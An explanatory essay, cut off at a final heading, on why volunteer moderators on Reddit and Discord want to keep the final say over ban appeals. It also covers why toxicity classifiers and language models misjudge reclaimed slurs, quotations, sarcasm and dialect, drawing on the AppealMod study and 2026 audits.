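# Why moderators resist fully automated ban appeals

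## What is a ban appeal, and where can automation enter it?

A ban appeal is a banned user's request to lift the ban. Such requests arise wherever a platform lets communities run themselves, as with subreddits on Reddit, groups on Facebook, servers on Discord and channels on Twitch. Unpaid members of these communities, known as volunteer moderators, write the rules, remove content that breaks them, ban people and handle the resulting complaints. Software has helped them find and remove bad posts for more than a decade, and it can now also read and answer appeals.

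Much of the evidence on what moderators think of automating appeals comes from one project, *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im et al., 2023). The researchers interviewed Reddit moderators in 2021, then built and tested a tool with the team that runs r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members. The moderators wanted less work and fewer abusive messages. They also wanted to decide every appeal themselves, partly because they expected that software would reject sincere appeals containing offensive words and that users would learn which answers a predictable system accepts.

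### One ban from start to finish

r/pics has a strict policy on when a user may call a picture their "original content". One user breached it, and the moderators imposed a ban. On Reddit a ban triggers a message to the user, which should give the reason. It arrives through modmail, a messaging system that the whole moderation team shares, so that any moderator can read and answer what comes back.

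The user wrote back a single sentence. Reddit automatically treats a user's first reply to a ban message as the appeal, so that sentence was the appeal. There was no form or minimum length, and an angry insult would also have counted. The moderators could use the modmail screen to look up the user's past behaviour elsewhere on Reddit. They asked for an explanation to find out whether the user would accept responsibility. After some further messages, they lifted the ban.

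Moderators can respond to an appeal in four ways. They can grant or deny it at once. They can ask questions first, as the r/pics team did here. They can ignore the message and hide it from the inbox, which leaves the ban in place. Or they can mute the user, which blocks further messages for up to 28 days. Reddit requires moderators to allow appeals, but this does not guarantee a reply.

Small problems also occur before anyone judges an appeal. During a three-week trial in r/pics in January 2022, four of the 88 users who appealed had received a ban message that gave no reason, because of a bug in a tool that moderators used on their phones. Of the 34 users who later answered written questions about their ban, 11 said they did not know why they were banned.

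Some people appeal because they think the ban was a mistake, perhaps because the moderator missed the context or did not get a joke. Others admit the offence and want a second chance. Communities differ in how much room they leave for each kind of appeal. *Appeal a Ban*, the appeals page of the technical-help community rtech.support, requires users to admit wrongdoing directly, state that they have since read and understood the rules, and give an assurance that it will not happen again. It forbids excuses and arguments, so a user who believes the moderators were wrong can hardly write an acceptable appeal. The r/pics moderators had no such template and used the conversation to find out which kind of appeal they had.

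### Community bans and platform bans

A subreddit ban shuts a person out of one community but not the rest of the site. Reddit can also suspend an account from the whole site, and different people handle those suspensions. In a filing to the state of California for the last quarter of 2023, Reddit distinguished moderators, who set and enforce the rules of their own subreddits, from admins, the employees who enforce a single Content Policy everywhere. Admins are platform reviewers, meaning people paid by a platform or its contractor to apply platform-wide rules.

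The two systems overlap in places. A user who returns to a subreddit under a second account to evade a ban usually loses that account across all of Reddit. Moderators decide day to day who stays in their communities, but the User Agreement that Reddit attached to its filing for the first half of 2024 calls moderating "an unofficial, voluntary position" and allows the company to overturn any moderator's decision, without obliging it to do so.

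Evidence about site-wide bans does not necessarily apply to subreddit bans, or vice versa. In the last quarter of 2023, Reddit received 12,970 appeals against site-wide penalties for hateful content and reversed 2,075 penalties, about 16%. Reddit judged those appeals under one policy for all users, whereas a volunteer who hears a subreddit appeal may have helped write the rule, may have imposed the ban, and will have to deal with the user again if the appeal succeeds. Volunteers could easily reverse a larger or smaller share of bans.

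### The number of appeals

Atreja and colleagues cite Reddit's transparency report, which counted more than 4.9 million users banned from subreddits in 2021. (They call these bans permanent in one passage but not in another, so the total may include temporary ones.) If 5% of those users had appealed, moderators would have had about 250,000 appeals. The 5% is an assumption. At 1% the total would be about 50,000, and at 10% nearly half a million. The count is also five years old, and by August 2026 Reddit had more than 130 million daily visitors in over 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). These estimates therefore indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

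The 88 appeals in the r/pics trial came to about four a day, for a team that had eight members the previous autumn. That is not many messages, but a one-line appeal can require moderators to search the user's posting history and ask several rounds of questions, on top of all their other moderation work.

### Five points at which software can act

Between the offending post and the answer to the appeal, software can take over at five points.

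1. **Detecting a violation.** In r/pics a bot deletes any comment that contains a certain homophobic slur. One user misspelled the word on purpose to slip past the bot, and got a ban for it.
2. **Imposing the ban.** Some streamers on Twitch already use third-party tools that ban users as well as picking out problem messages.
3. **Collecting the appeal.** AppealMod, the tool that Atreja and colleagues built, answers a banned user's first message with a link to a form. Moderators see the appeal only after the user has completed it.
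4. **Recommending an outcome.** Software reads the appeal and suggests an answer, which a moderator can accept or throw away. Reddit announced something similar for removed posts in March 2026, when it gave moderators AI-suggested removal reasons, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.
5. **Deciding the appeal.** Software lifts the ban or upholds it, and that is the result.

"Fully automated" here means that software decides the appeal without a person. If a moderator has to approve the verdict, the appeal is not fully automated, even if software detects the violation, bans the user, asks the user questions and drafts the verdict.

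In that case, the moderator keeps the final say, which is the power to make the decision that takes effect. Someone who checks a sample of the software's verdicts a week later does not have the final say. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when an automated process cannot complete a decision without a person's judgement. This does not guarantee good decisions, because a moderator can formally be in the loop while approving every suggestion unread.

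Collecting an appeal can also come close to deciding it. AppealMod keeps an appeal hidden from moderators if the user never finishes the form. For a user who gives up, the effect is the same as a refusal, because the ban stands even though neither the software nor a moderator has ruled on the appeal.

Automation is already routine at the first point. In the last quarter of 2023, Reddit counted about 3.3 million removed posts, comments and messages that users or Reddit had flagged as possible harassment. AutoModerator, a tool that volunteers configure for their own subreddits, was first to remove about 1.49 million of them. Reddit's own automated systems were first to remove about 620,000, and community moderators about 780,000. Software therefore made roughly 65% of the first removals. Many moderators who object to automated appeals rely on automation every day for the step that leads to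 bans, so they are mostly not objecting to automation as such.

### Three kinds of software

An automated reviewer is software that decides an appeal or recommends a decision. It can use keyword rules, a classifier's score, or a language model's interpretation of the rules.

Keyword rules are the oldest and simplest kind of automation. Chad Birch, a Reddit user, built AutoModerator to help him moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). Moderators list words or patterns and choose what happens to a post that matches. The tool catches every match and nothing else, so a deliberate misspelling could get past the bot in r/pics.

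A matching rule also flags a word regardless of why it was used. MIT Technology Review gave the example of posts in 2016 discussing Donald Trump's remark about grabbing a woman's genitals. A filter would flag such posts for offensive language even though that language was their subject, and users then had to ask a moderator to restore them. Harmless speech that a system flags as a violation is called a false positive. In appeals, the term also covers a sincere appeal that a system mistakes for abuse.

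A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples and returns a score instead of a yes or no. The best known in this field is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning roughly that it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Someone must then pick a threshold, the score at which a text counts as toxic. Atreja and colleagues, who used Perspective to measure abuse in appeals and not to decide them, set theirs at 0.7 and also tried 0.5 and 0.9. A message that scores 0.6 is toxic only at the lowest of these settings. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also produces more false positives. Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone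 tool of this kind.

The main change has been the development of language models that can take a community's rules as ordinary text. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, gives a simple example. The researchers gave six models a subreddit's name, description and rules, along with one comment, and had each model answer "approve" or "remove", naming the broken rule if it answered "remove". Researchers call this policy-as-prompt. It is attractive because moderators can change the system's behaviour by editing a sentence, without retraining the model.

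To check an appeal against rtech.support's requirements, a keyword rule could look for a phrase such as "I have read the rules", and a classifier could score the message for hostility. A language model could take all the requirements as written and judge whether the message meets them, however the user phrased it. Only the language model comes close to what a moderator does with an appeal, so the case for full automation now rests mostly on language models.

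Reddit is moving its enforcement tools the same way. In August 2026 it widened access to Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a subreddit's rule. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it sends suspected violations to their review queue, filters them or removes them. They can try a rule on old posts first and read logs of what the system did. More than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by the time access widened, and new subreddits get it from the start. Horne (2026) reported in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that Reddit did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Over time, Reddit intends Rules Hub and related tools to take over AutoModerator's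 enforcement work, while AutoModerator keeps its other functions. Rules Hub acts on posts and comments, and does not offer banning users or answering appeals.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the developer's instructions to a model take priority over a moderator's, so a rule worded as absolute is in practice only a request. Theirs is a short position paper with no new experiment, and some of the unreliability it describes may shrink as models improve. But they also argue that, however accurate models are, they should only assist the people who decide, because users should be able to contest a moderation decision and a model cannot take responsibility for one. A subreddit that sets Rules Hub to remove posts automatically already exceeds that limit, and the first person to look at a case there may be the moderator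 who opens the user's complaint.

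## Why do moderators want the final say?

Between April and July 2021, Atreja interviewed nine Reddit moderators, who together moderated more than 100 subreddits, about the main difficulties of their work. The moderators kept bringing up ban appeals. Earlier research had barely covered how volunteers handle them, so Atreja and colleagues devoted a second round of interviews to appeals alone.

Three of the nine took part in that round, one each from r/pics, r/soccer and r/politicalhumor. They explained how they handled appeals and looked up old ones as examples. The researchers then took a proposal to the r/pics team. Three of its eight members joined design sessions on Zoom in October and November 2021, and five commented in writing. They saw a flowchart of the proposed process and a mock conversation between a bot and a user.

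The researchers drew five needs from all this. Moderators wanted:

1. less work, with more of the effort of an appeal falling on the user who makes it;
2. to see whether the user had reflected on the behaviour that led to the ban;
3. to find out whether the user understood the community's norms;
4. protection from abusive messages;
5. a chance to talk to the user directly before deciding.

Atreja and colleagues report moderators' desire for the final say as a separate finding, and their tool leaves every decision to a moderator. The moderators' two explicit objections to letting software decide were false positives and adversarial adaptation, in which users change what they write once they learn how a system responds. The researchers quote one moderator for each objection.

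Both are predictions about how software would perform, so better software could in principle prove them wrong. The moderators' accounts of how they handle appeals include other reasons, some of which have little to do with accuracy.

Only seven people in the study discussed appeals, counting the r/pics moderator who took part in both stages once. All seven were men from communities with at least 1.5 million members, and five of them moderated at least 19 subreddits each. Recruitment began in communities where the first author could show a real interest, and further participants were found through introductions. The three who gave a second interview had also said they would like to help design a tool. They are therefore unlikely to be Reddit's strongest opponents of automation, which makes their refusal to hand over decisions more telling. But the sample cannot show how common the refusal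 is, and it provides no evidence about small communities.

### Account history and intent

The text of an appeal was only a small part of what these moderators looked at. They first checked how the user behaved elsewhere on Reddit. An account several years old and active in many communities counted in the user's favour, while a history full of vaccine conspiracy theories counted against them. Because sarcasm is hard to recognise in a single comment, the r/politicalhumor moderator also used the history to work out what the offending post had meant, checking whether the user was "a normal person, or if they're just a horrible person".

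Moderators also had records that nobody else could see. Most of this moderator's bans followed a third offence, and his team tracked offences in notes on users' accounts. An old account without notes was a good sign. When there was little record to check, because the account was new or the user had deleted old posts, moderators questioned the user instead.

Later research found the same habit beyond Reddit. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky for Google's Jigsaw unit and the research firm ReD Associates. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members, watched moderators' private discussions, and asked moderators to go through particular decisions step by step. They studied moderation in general, not appeals.

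One case comes from a subreddit about gender and identity, where a user posted a long personal story containing the phrase "I'm a real woman". This could be a statement about the writer's own identity or a jab at trans women. The moderator checked the user's profile, found activity in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and the user. In another subreddit, a long-standing member wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator did not think the member meant to start violence, but remembered that the phrase had set off fights before and removed the comment without a warning. The first decision depended on who was speaking, and the second on how other people would react.

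These cases do not prove that a person has to gather the evidence. Software can read ten years of posts faster than any moderator, and moderators would welcome the help. Abonizio and colleagues held a two-day workshop with nine moderators and Jigsaw's engineers, where several moderators independently sketched a tool that would summarise a user's join date, recent posts, earlier penalties and other communities. They were happy to let software collect the evidence as long as they could decide what it meant.

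Giving software an accurate account of the rules would be harder. In all 13 communities, moderators relaxed the written rules at certain times or places. A Discord server about UFOs prohibited personal attacks and spam, yet it had a conflict-resolution channel where members called each other names for hours, though moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying. An automated reviewer that had only the posted rules could uphold a ban for an insult that these moderators would have allowed. The moderators could describe this exception in a prompt, but people cannot easily write down exceptions they have not noticed making. When the researchers asked moderators to compare their decisions with their own guidelines, the two often failed to match.

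### Mistakes that come out in conversation

The moderators in the AppealMod study knew that their bans could be wrong. Talking to a user sometimes showed them that they had misread a comment. The r/politicalhumor moderator valued "that human touch" for this reason, adding that "it is just easier for people to correct the mistakes of people".

Moderators usually began by asking users why they thought they had been banned. They learned something about the user from an evasive or abusive answer, and a good explanation could help them reassess the ban. A system that accepts or rejects an appeal based on the first message would never get that explanation. This was a strong argument for a human reviewer in 2021, but it is weaker now that a language model can ask a follow-up question and take account of the reply. Moderators still learn from handling appeals themselves. A moderator who hears that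 a comment was a joke may recognise the next one, whereas a moderator whose software decided the appeal will find out about the mistake only by reading the log.

Talking to banned users is unpleasant. According to the r/politicalhumor moderator, some users sound scientific and superior at first, then turn "super vitriolic" as soon as anyone engages with them. Muting them helps only after the moderator has read the abuse. Direct contact therefore exposes moderators to abuse, and an automated reviewer would have protected them by removing that contact. The moderators asked for it anyway, so they evidently valued it highly.

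Users also seem to want a person to have the final say. Atreja and colleagues cite work by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people contesting a moderation decision almost always asked for a human to review it. But when Vaccaro and colleagues compared different appeal processes in an online experiment, participants did not rate any of them as fairer than the others. The scenarios were hypothetical and no appeal could change the outcome, so the ratings may reflect losing the appeal more than who decided it.

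### Judging whether someone is ready to return

Many of the questions moderators asked banned users had little to do with whether the ban was correct. Moderators told users to read the rules and explain which one they had broken, reasoning that a person who understands a rule is less likely to break it again. They looked for an apology, or at least some effort to explain the circumstances. One r/pics moderator asked for an appeal of at least 200 words as a sign of good faith. A user banned for spreading misinformation might have to say whether they would delete the posts and stop taking part in conspiracy communities.

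In an appeal of this kind, the reviewer has to decide whether the user is ready to return. That means predicting how the user will behave and deciding how much risk the community is prepared to take. Judging whether the ban was correct is a different task, for which the reviewer needs the post, its context and the rule. An appeal can deserve to succeed even when the ban was entirely correct.

Moderators on Discord think about appeals in much the same way. For *Mapping Community Appeals Systems*, Lee, Doan and colleagues (2025) spoke to 17 of them, nine in focus groups and eight individually, and mapped how their servers handle an appeal from the first review to the user's return. On many servers, moderators follow a structured process, work on cases together and use software to manage the volume. They aim to rehabilitate users, who should learn from the episode and rejoin the community. Lee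 and colleagues contrast this with the appeals systems of TikTok and YouTube, which exist mainly to overturn errors.

The Discord study is only partly independent support for the distinction, because Lee and colleagues cite the AppealMod research when they say that community moderators assess a user's readiness to return. Their own interviews do support the emphasis on second chances. But they recruited their focus groups only from moderators who already ran appeals systems, and these moderators probably believe in second chances more than most.

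Appeals also give volunteer moderators a chance to do work they find meaningful. Abonizio and colleagues distinguish "shielding", which means removing harmful posts and people, from "shepherding", which means coaching well-meaning users who have gone wrong. In one small Discord server, a moderator muted two regulars who were quarrelling, then wrote to each privately to hear what had happened and advise them on how to behave. Many moderators called this coaching the most meaningful part of their work and did not want software to take it over. They asked for tools to support it, such as editable explanations of the rules and summaries of a user's history. An appeal from someone who wants a second chance is a natural occasion for coaching. If software handled all such appeals, unpaid moderators would still have to deal with spam but would lose some of the work that makes volunteering worthwhile.

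There is limited evidence on how well moderators judge a user's readiness to return. During the four-month AppealMod trial in 2022, no user whose appeal succeeded was banned again. That is mildly reassuring, but four months is short, and the users whose appeals failed might have behaved just as well if they had been let back in.

A language model could check whether an apology names the right rule, and it might predict reoffending better than a tired volunteer does. Moderators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A support group for vulnerable people and a forum for political jokes could reasonably make different decisions about the same user. Moderators could set a threshold in advance and let software apply it, but the ones in these studies preferred to decide case by case.

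### Control over the tools

Moderators wanted to keep control over their software long before language models could read an appeal. Atreja and colleagues point to two older studies. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) built Crossmod, a Reddit bot that used machine learning across many communities to predict which comments moderators would remove. Moderators found such systems hard to understand and control, even when the systems outperformed rule-based tools. Jhaver and colleagues (2022) found that people who used word filters resisted replacing them with machine learning, partly because they wanted to keep control over what a system did and the effects it had.

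It makes sense for moderators who have to answer for the results to prefer a less accurate tool that they can explain and correct. When a keyword rule removes a harmless post, the moderator can find the word that triggered it, explain the removal to the user and change the rule the same evening. A classifier may make fewer mistakes overall but leave the moderator unable to explain any one of them or prevent the next. Rules also create work. In earlier research on AutoModerator, Jhaver and colleagues found that moderation teams had to maintain bots, train people to use them and coordinate changes.

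Language models remove part of this difficulty, since a moderator can write the rule in ordinary words. At the Jigsaw workshop, moderators tried a prototype with one box for their community's rules and another for past posts. They could reword a rule and see at once how the system's response changed. Abonizio and colleagues report that this made the moderators less anxious about automation and that they became less sceptical as they used the prototype. The finding needs repeating elsewhere, because Jigsaw was developing the product and nine people willing to spend two days with its engineers are not typical moderators. It fits the older studies, in which moderators objected to systems they could not understand or adjust.

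Moderators can control the wording of an instruction without controlling the result. A moderator can read the instruction "remove personal attacks" but cannot see how a model will apply it to an untested comment. Previews on old posts reduce this uncertainty, and logs help moderators work out afterwards what went wrong.

### Reactions to Reddit's AI enforcement in 2026

Reddit tested these attitudes in practice on 5 August 2026, when it announced wider access to Rules Hub, its system for enforcing subreddit rules with language models. The company presented the change largely as a benefit to newcomers. In the passages that Stuff (2026) reproduced, Reddit complained of "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds". Karma is the score an account earns from other users' votes, and many subreddits automatically remove posts from new or low-karma accounts to keep out spam. Reddit hopes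 that better detection will let subreddits rely less on these filters.

In the announcement, Reddit also left the tool's settings to moderators. According to The Next Web, it promised not to change existing enforcement workflows until it had tested and proven the replacements with moderators.

In *Reddit mods*, a short newsletter item, Scott quotes moderators who were unimpressed by Rules Hub. They were replying on r/modnews, the forum where Reddit tells moderators about new tools. One wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that were not broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that migration remained the goal.

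This evidence is thin, since it consists of two secondhand comments from people annoyed enough to reply, but the complaints are still informative. Both commenters were defending AutoModerator, which removes posts without a moderator's approval, against a newer system that in one subreddit could do only a quarter of the job. Neither demanded that a person look at every post.

Moderators already accept a lot of automation. Reddit reported that they removed more than 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, 68.6% of them through automated systems such as AutoModerator. Many of these removals were for routine matters such as formatting or off-topic posts. Thousands of moderators also use Post & Comment Guidance, which helps users understand what a community expects. For example, PiunikaWeb reported that the posting tool can now check links against a community's rules and warn the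 user before the post goes live, so nobody has to remove it later.

Moderators accept more automation when the alternative is no moderation at all. One participant in the Jigsaw study, who helps run a local community in an area prone to natural disasters, thought that an overzealous AI "would be fine during a hurricane", when the whole moderation team might lose access. Others were interested in using AI during sudden surges of posts, such as in an election season. People interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review for an article on AI moderation at Digg, another discussion site, supported using it against bots, fraud, and child sexual abuse material, which people would then be spared from viewing. One of them, Conti, doubted that AI could calm someone down, because most people would not accept that from a chatbot.

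These reactions are not directly about appeals, which Rules Hub does not handle, but they suggest that moderators mind automation least when a violation is obvious or when nobody else can act in an emergency. Users usually appeal because they dispute the violation or want forgiveness, so moderators' daily reliance on AutoModerator is a poor guide to what automation they would accept in appeals.

How much moderators trust Reddit also matters. In 2023 Reddit raised the price of access to its data, which forced popular third-party apps to shut down and led to a protest across the site. In August 2026 it announced further restrictions on its public interface for outside software, along with $1 million to help developers move to its own platform. The AppealMod bot ran through that public interface with a moderator's permissions. A team building its own appeals tool today would depend more on Reddit's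 goodwill. A moderator might resist an automated reviewer from Reddit but welcome the same software from a colleague.

### Whether the final say protects moderators

A less flattering explanation is that moderators want the final say because it gives them power, and that their "judgement" leaves room for prejudice. Several practices they described give grounds for this suspicion. One r/pics moderator held frequent comments in subreddits known for racism against a user banned for a racist remark. But someone who goes to those subreddits to argue with racists would have the same communities on their profile, and a moderator would have to read the comments to tell the difference.

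More troubling, moderators told Atreja and colleagues that they were less likely to grant an appeal from a user who did not accept their mistake or who blamed the moderators. They also said that talking to users revealed bans that were the moderators' own fault. A wrongly banned user has good reason to blame them, but may do better by apologising for something that was never an offence. Few moderators would be fair-minded enough to tell a justified complaint from defiance, especially if they had imposed the ban themselves.

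Abonizio and colleagues saw cases where two moderators reached different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community. Reddit has also worried about too few people having too much influence. Its 2025 plan, described in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*, limited how many high-traffic subreddits one person could moderate and provided for removing those who stayed over the limit. The company wanted a foundation that allowed for "diverse perspectives and experiences". As the title indicates, not all moderators welcomed the plan.

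The interviews cannot show how much of moderators' wish for control comes from concern for users and how much from attachment to power. Atreja and colleagues, like the other two teams, relied mainly on moderators' own accounts of their motives, and moderators are unlikely to tell a researcher that they enjoy having power over users. The samples were also small, with seven people interviewed about Reddit appeals, 17 about Discord, and 26 about moderation more generally. The studies may have missed both moderators who oppose AI and those who would welcome it. Abonizio and colleagues had difficulty recruiting because many moderators did not want to be linked to AI research, while overworked moderators who would gladly let software answer every appeal have little reason to sit through a long interview about how carefully they decide.

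Even if the suspicion is right, handing appeals to software would not necessarily take power away from moderators. In a system like Rules Hub, moderators would still write the rules, choose which ones the software applies and decide how strictly it acts. A moderator with a grudge against a certain kind of user could write it into the instructions, which the user would never see. Software might treat appeals more consistently. A log of its decisions could also expose a pattern that is now hidden in hundreds of private conversations, but only if someone other than the moderators read it. A simpler safeguard against moderators defending their own bans is to give the appeal to a colleague who had no part in the ban.

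## Why do automated systems misread reclaimed slurs, quotations and sarcasm?

A moderator of r/pics gave Atreja and colleagues an example of the false positives that moderators expect from automated appeals. In the example, a banned user asks what is wrong with saying a certain anti-gay slur. The moderator did not want a bot to ignore this appeal, because the user is "asking a question about that word" and a conversation might still help. Software that reacts to the slur would treat the question as more abuse and leave the ban in place.

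The user in this example is talking about the slur, not reclaiming it. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use to express pride, solidarity or familiarity, and the question gives no sign that the user is gay or fond of the word. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a sentence saying that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Reclaimed slurs and mentioned slurs need different remedies in moderation, because software could follow an instruction to let gay users call themselves by the slur and still reject the question.

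### What the text leaves out

Sarcasm and dialect can also make a harmless message look abusive. In each case, the reader needs context that the message may not contain.

To interpret a reclaimed slur, a reader has to know who is speaking and to whom. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected posts containing slurs and asked members of the targeted groups about them. In one post, the writer is amazed that somebody "DOUBLED DOWN", and refers to that person by the n-word, spelled with a final "a". This could be ordinary teasing between Black friends or racist abuse from a white stranger. One interviewee said that the "-er" ending suggests malice more strongly, but the spelling is only a hint because anybody can type either version.

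To classify a quotation correctly, a system must identify whose words it contains and what the writer thinks of them. Gligorić and colleagues give the example of a reply that traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. The reply repeats a complete antisemitic claim in order to reject it. Its grammar makes the rejection clear, but people online often leave out quotation marks, and they may quote a song without naming it.

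Automated systems can misread sarcasm because the text may not show what the writer really believes. One post in the dataset of Chance and colleagues strings together several slurs in the voice of someone who thinks being a Nazi makes them quirky, and ends by condemning people who talk like this. Without that ending, a stranger could easily mistake the parody for a sincere post. Users of a forum full of political jokes often leave out this kind of clarification.

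Dialect poses a different problem, because the writer may simply be using a word in its ordinary local sense. Another post remarks that smoking 20 of something at once "is insanity", using a British word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, also scores how likely a text is to attack someone's identity. Its score for this post was 0.70 higher than the share of LGBTQ+ annotators who wanted the post reported if its author belonged to their community. Readers who know British English can tell the meaning from the verb "smoking", but readers who don't know a dialect may have no such clue and may mistake its everyday grammar or vocabulary for hostility.

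### Why an honest appeal can look abusive

People who appeal often have to discuss the offensive thing they wrote, and they may repeat the exact words, whether they want to admit the offence or think the moderator misread them. Atreja and colleagues saw this when they used Perspective to measure abuse in appeals. One user admitted telling someone to "go fuck yourself" for being disrespectful to women, and accepted that it was wrong to act in anger. Perspective scored the message 0.8 for toxicity, above the researchers' main threshold of 0.7, so the apology counted as toxic.

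If an automated reviewer applied the same threshold, it would favour evasive users over candid ones. A user could write "I'm sorry for what I said, it won't happen again" and get a low score, although this tells a moderator almost nothing. An appeal that explained the offence as fully as moderators wanted would often contain language that a toxicity filter penalises. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the apology quoted earlier pass, but it would also let more abuse through.

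The appeal form that Atreja and colleagues built adds to the difficulty. After a pilot, they made users begin by copying the ban reason from the moderators' message, to make sure they read it. If that message names the offending word, a user who follows the instruction submits the word again. The form also has users describe their behaviour and what led to it.

The researchers knew that Perspective handles quotations badly, so they did not use it on the form answers. Instead, one of them and a second rater read the answers and counted only new abuse, not quotations from the original offence. They still used Perspective for messages outside the form, reasoning that quotations would inflate the scores equally among users who received the form and users who did not. That works for comparing two groups, but it would not help an individual user whose appeal a filter had rejected.

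In an appeal, the user can add context that the post left out, for example by saying that the flagged line was a lyric or that everyone in the thread was a friend. A language model reviewing the appeal would then have more information than the software that flagged the post, but it would still have to assess whether the user's explanation was true.

### Evidence from older systems

Researchers noticed the problem before language models could read appeals. Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes reported in 2021 that Perspective rated some drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use insults affectionately. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag tweets written in African American English. The detectors had learned from labels by people who often marked inoffensive phrases in that dialect as offensive.

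Gligorić and colleagues showed models pairs of messages, each made up of a hateful or misleading statement and a reply that challenged it, and asked whether the problematic language was used or mentioned. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

They also asked whether each message was itself hateful, which is closer to the question moderators face. GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 9% of the replies to hate, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. Across hate and misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies in which it had confused mention with use, and under 5% of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. The hate-speech sample was small, with margins of error of five to nine percentage points for GPT-4, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. But the results suggest that models can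 learn to recognise mentions, since the sentence itself often shows that the writer is talking about someone else's words.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed use is harder to test because the answer may depend on a person about whom the software has no information. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit that appeared in November as platforms were moving from Perspective to language models, compared eight systems with Perspective, the older standard. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were moderation tools (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI).

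The audit used the 300 posts from *IYKYK*, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay slur and "bitch". At least five annotators from the community concerned had labelled each post. For one question, they assumed that the author belonged to their community and said whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie among members, or neither. Chance and Chang counted the first two answers as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory", and took the majority view. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

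The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation had to choose one of these two labels and explain their choice. The other tools only flag or score content, so Chance and Chang treated a flag, or a score above a threshold, as a "derogatory" label.

They measured agreement between each system and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

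A system that labels half the posts "reclaimed" at random will agree with the annotators on about 50% of the posts. If a better system also labels half the posts "reclaimed" but agrees on 65%, its kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.30. Perfect agreement gives 1, guessing gives 0, and a negative value means the system did worse than guessing.

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The systems did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word, where every value was negative except Llama 3's, at 0.04. Moderation tools did no better as a group than general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it was in effect detecting the presence of a slur. LlamaGuard 3 gave hate as the reason for almost everything it flagged, whether or not the annotators considered the slur reclaimed.

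Chance and Chang also asked five of the systems to classify how each post used the slur, with eight options that included quotation, sarcasm and discussion of the slur itself. This classification is close to what a moderator needs to know about an appeal. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o matched the annotators on 35% of posts and Llama 3 on 23%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Adding definitions of the eight categories to the prompt raised these figures to 40% and 30%, but WildChat fell from 28% to 5% because it began putting almost every post in the same three categories.

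### How ShieldGemma's score rose without better judgement

Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma, a model that takes a written policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. The standard policy prohibits hate speech and specifically mentions racial slurs. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit.

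F1 combines the share of posts labelled "reclaimed" that really are reclaimed with the share of all reclaimed posts that the system finds. ShieldGemma's F1 rose mostly because it had become more lenient, rather than better at understanding the posts. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma counts a post as a violation above 0.5, so a reduction of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63. Because most of the posts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, lower scores for both kinds of post corrected more mistakes than they caused.

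Overall, the scores fell twice as much for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, but the results for individual slurs make it doubtful that this reflects an ability to tell the two apart. For the n-word, the scores fell almost equally, by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For "bitch", they fell slightly more for derogatory posts, the opposite of what such an ability would produce.

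An F1 of 0.64 means little with this mix of posts. A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time and would find all the reclaimed posts, giving it an F1 of about 0.74, which is higher than the improved ShieldGemma's.

Of the other systems, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation agreed with the annotators more often after Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the instructions, while Llama 3 and WildChat did worse. Even when their judgements did not improve, the models began repeating words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", in their explanations. They also used terms from that definition to explain why a post was derogatory. A moderator reading such an explanation could easily believe that the model had applied the definition carefully.

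### How much the audit can show

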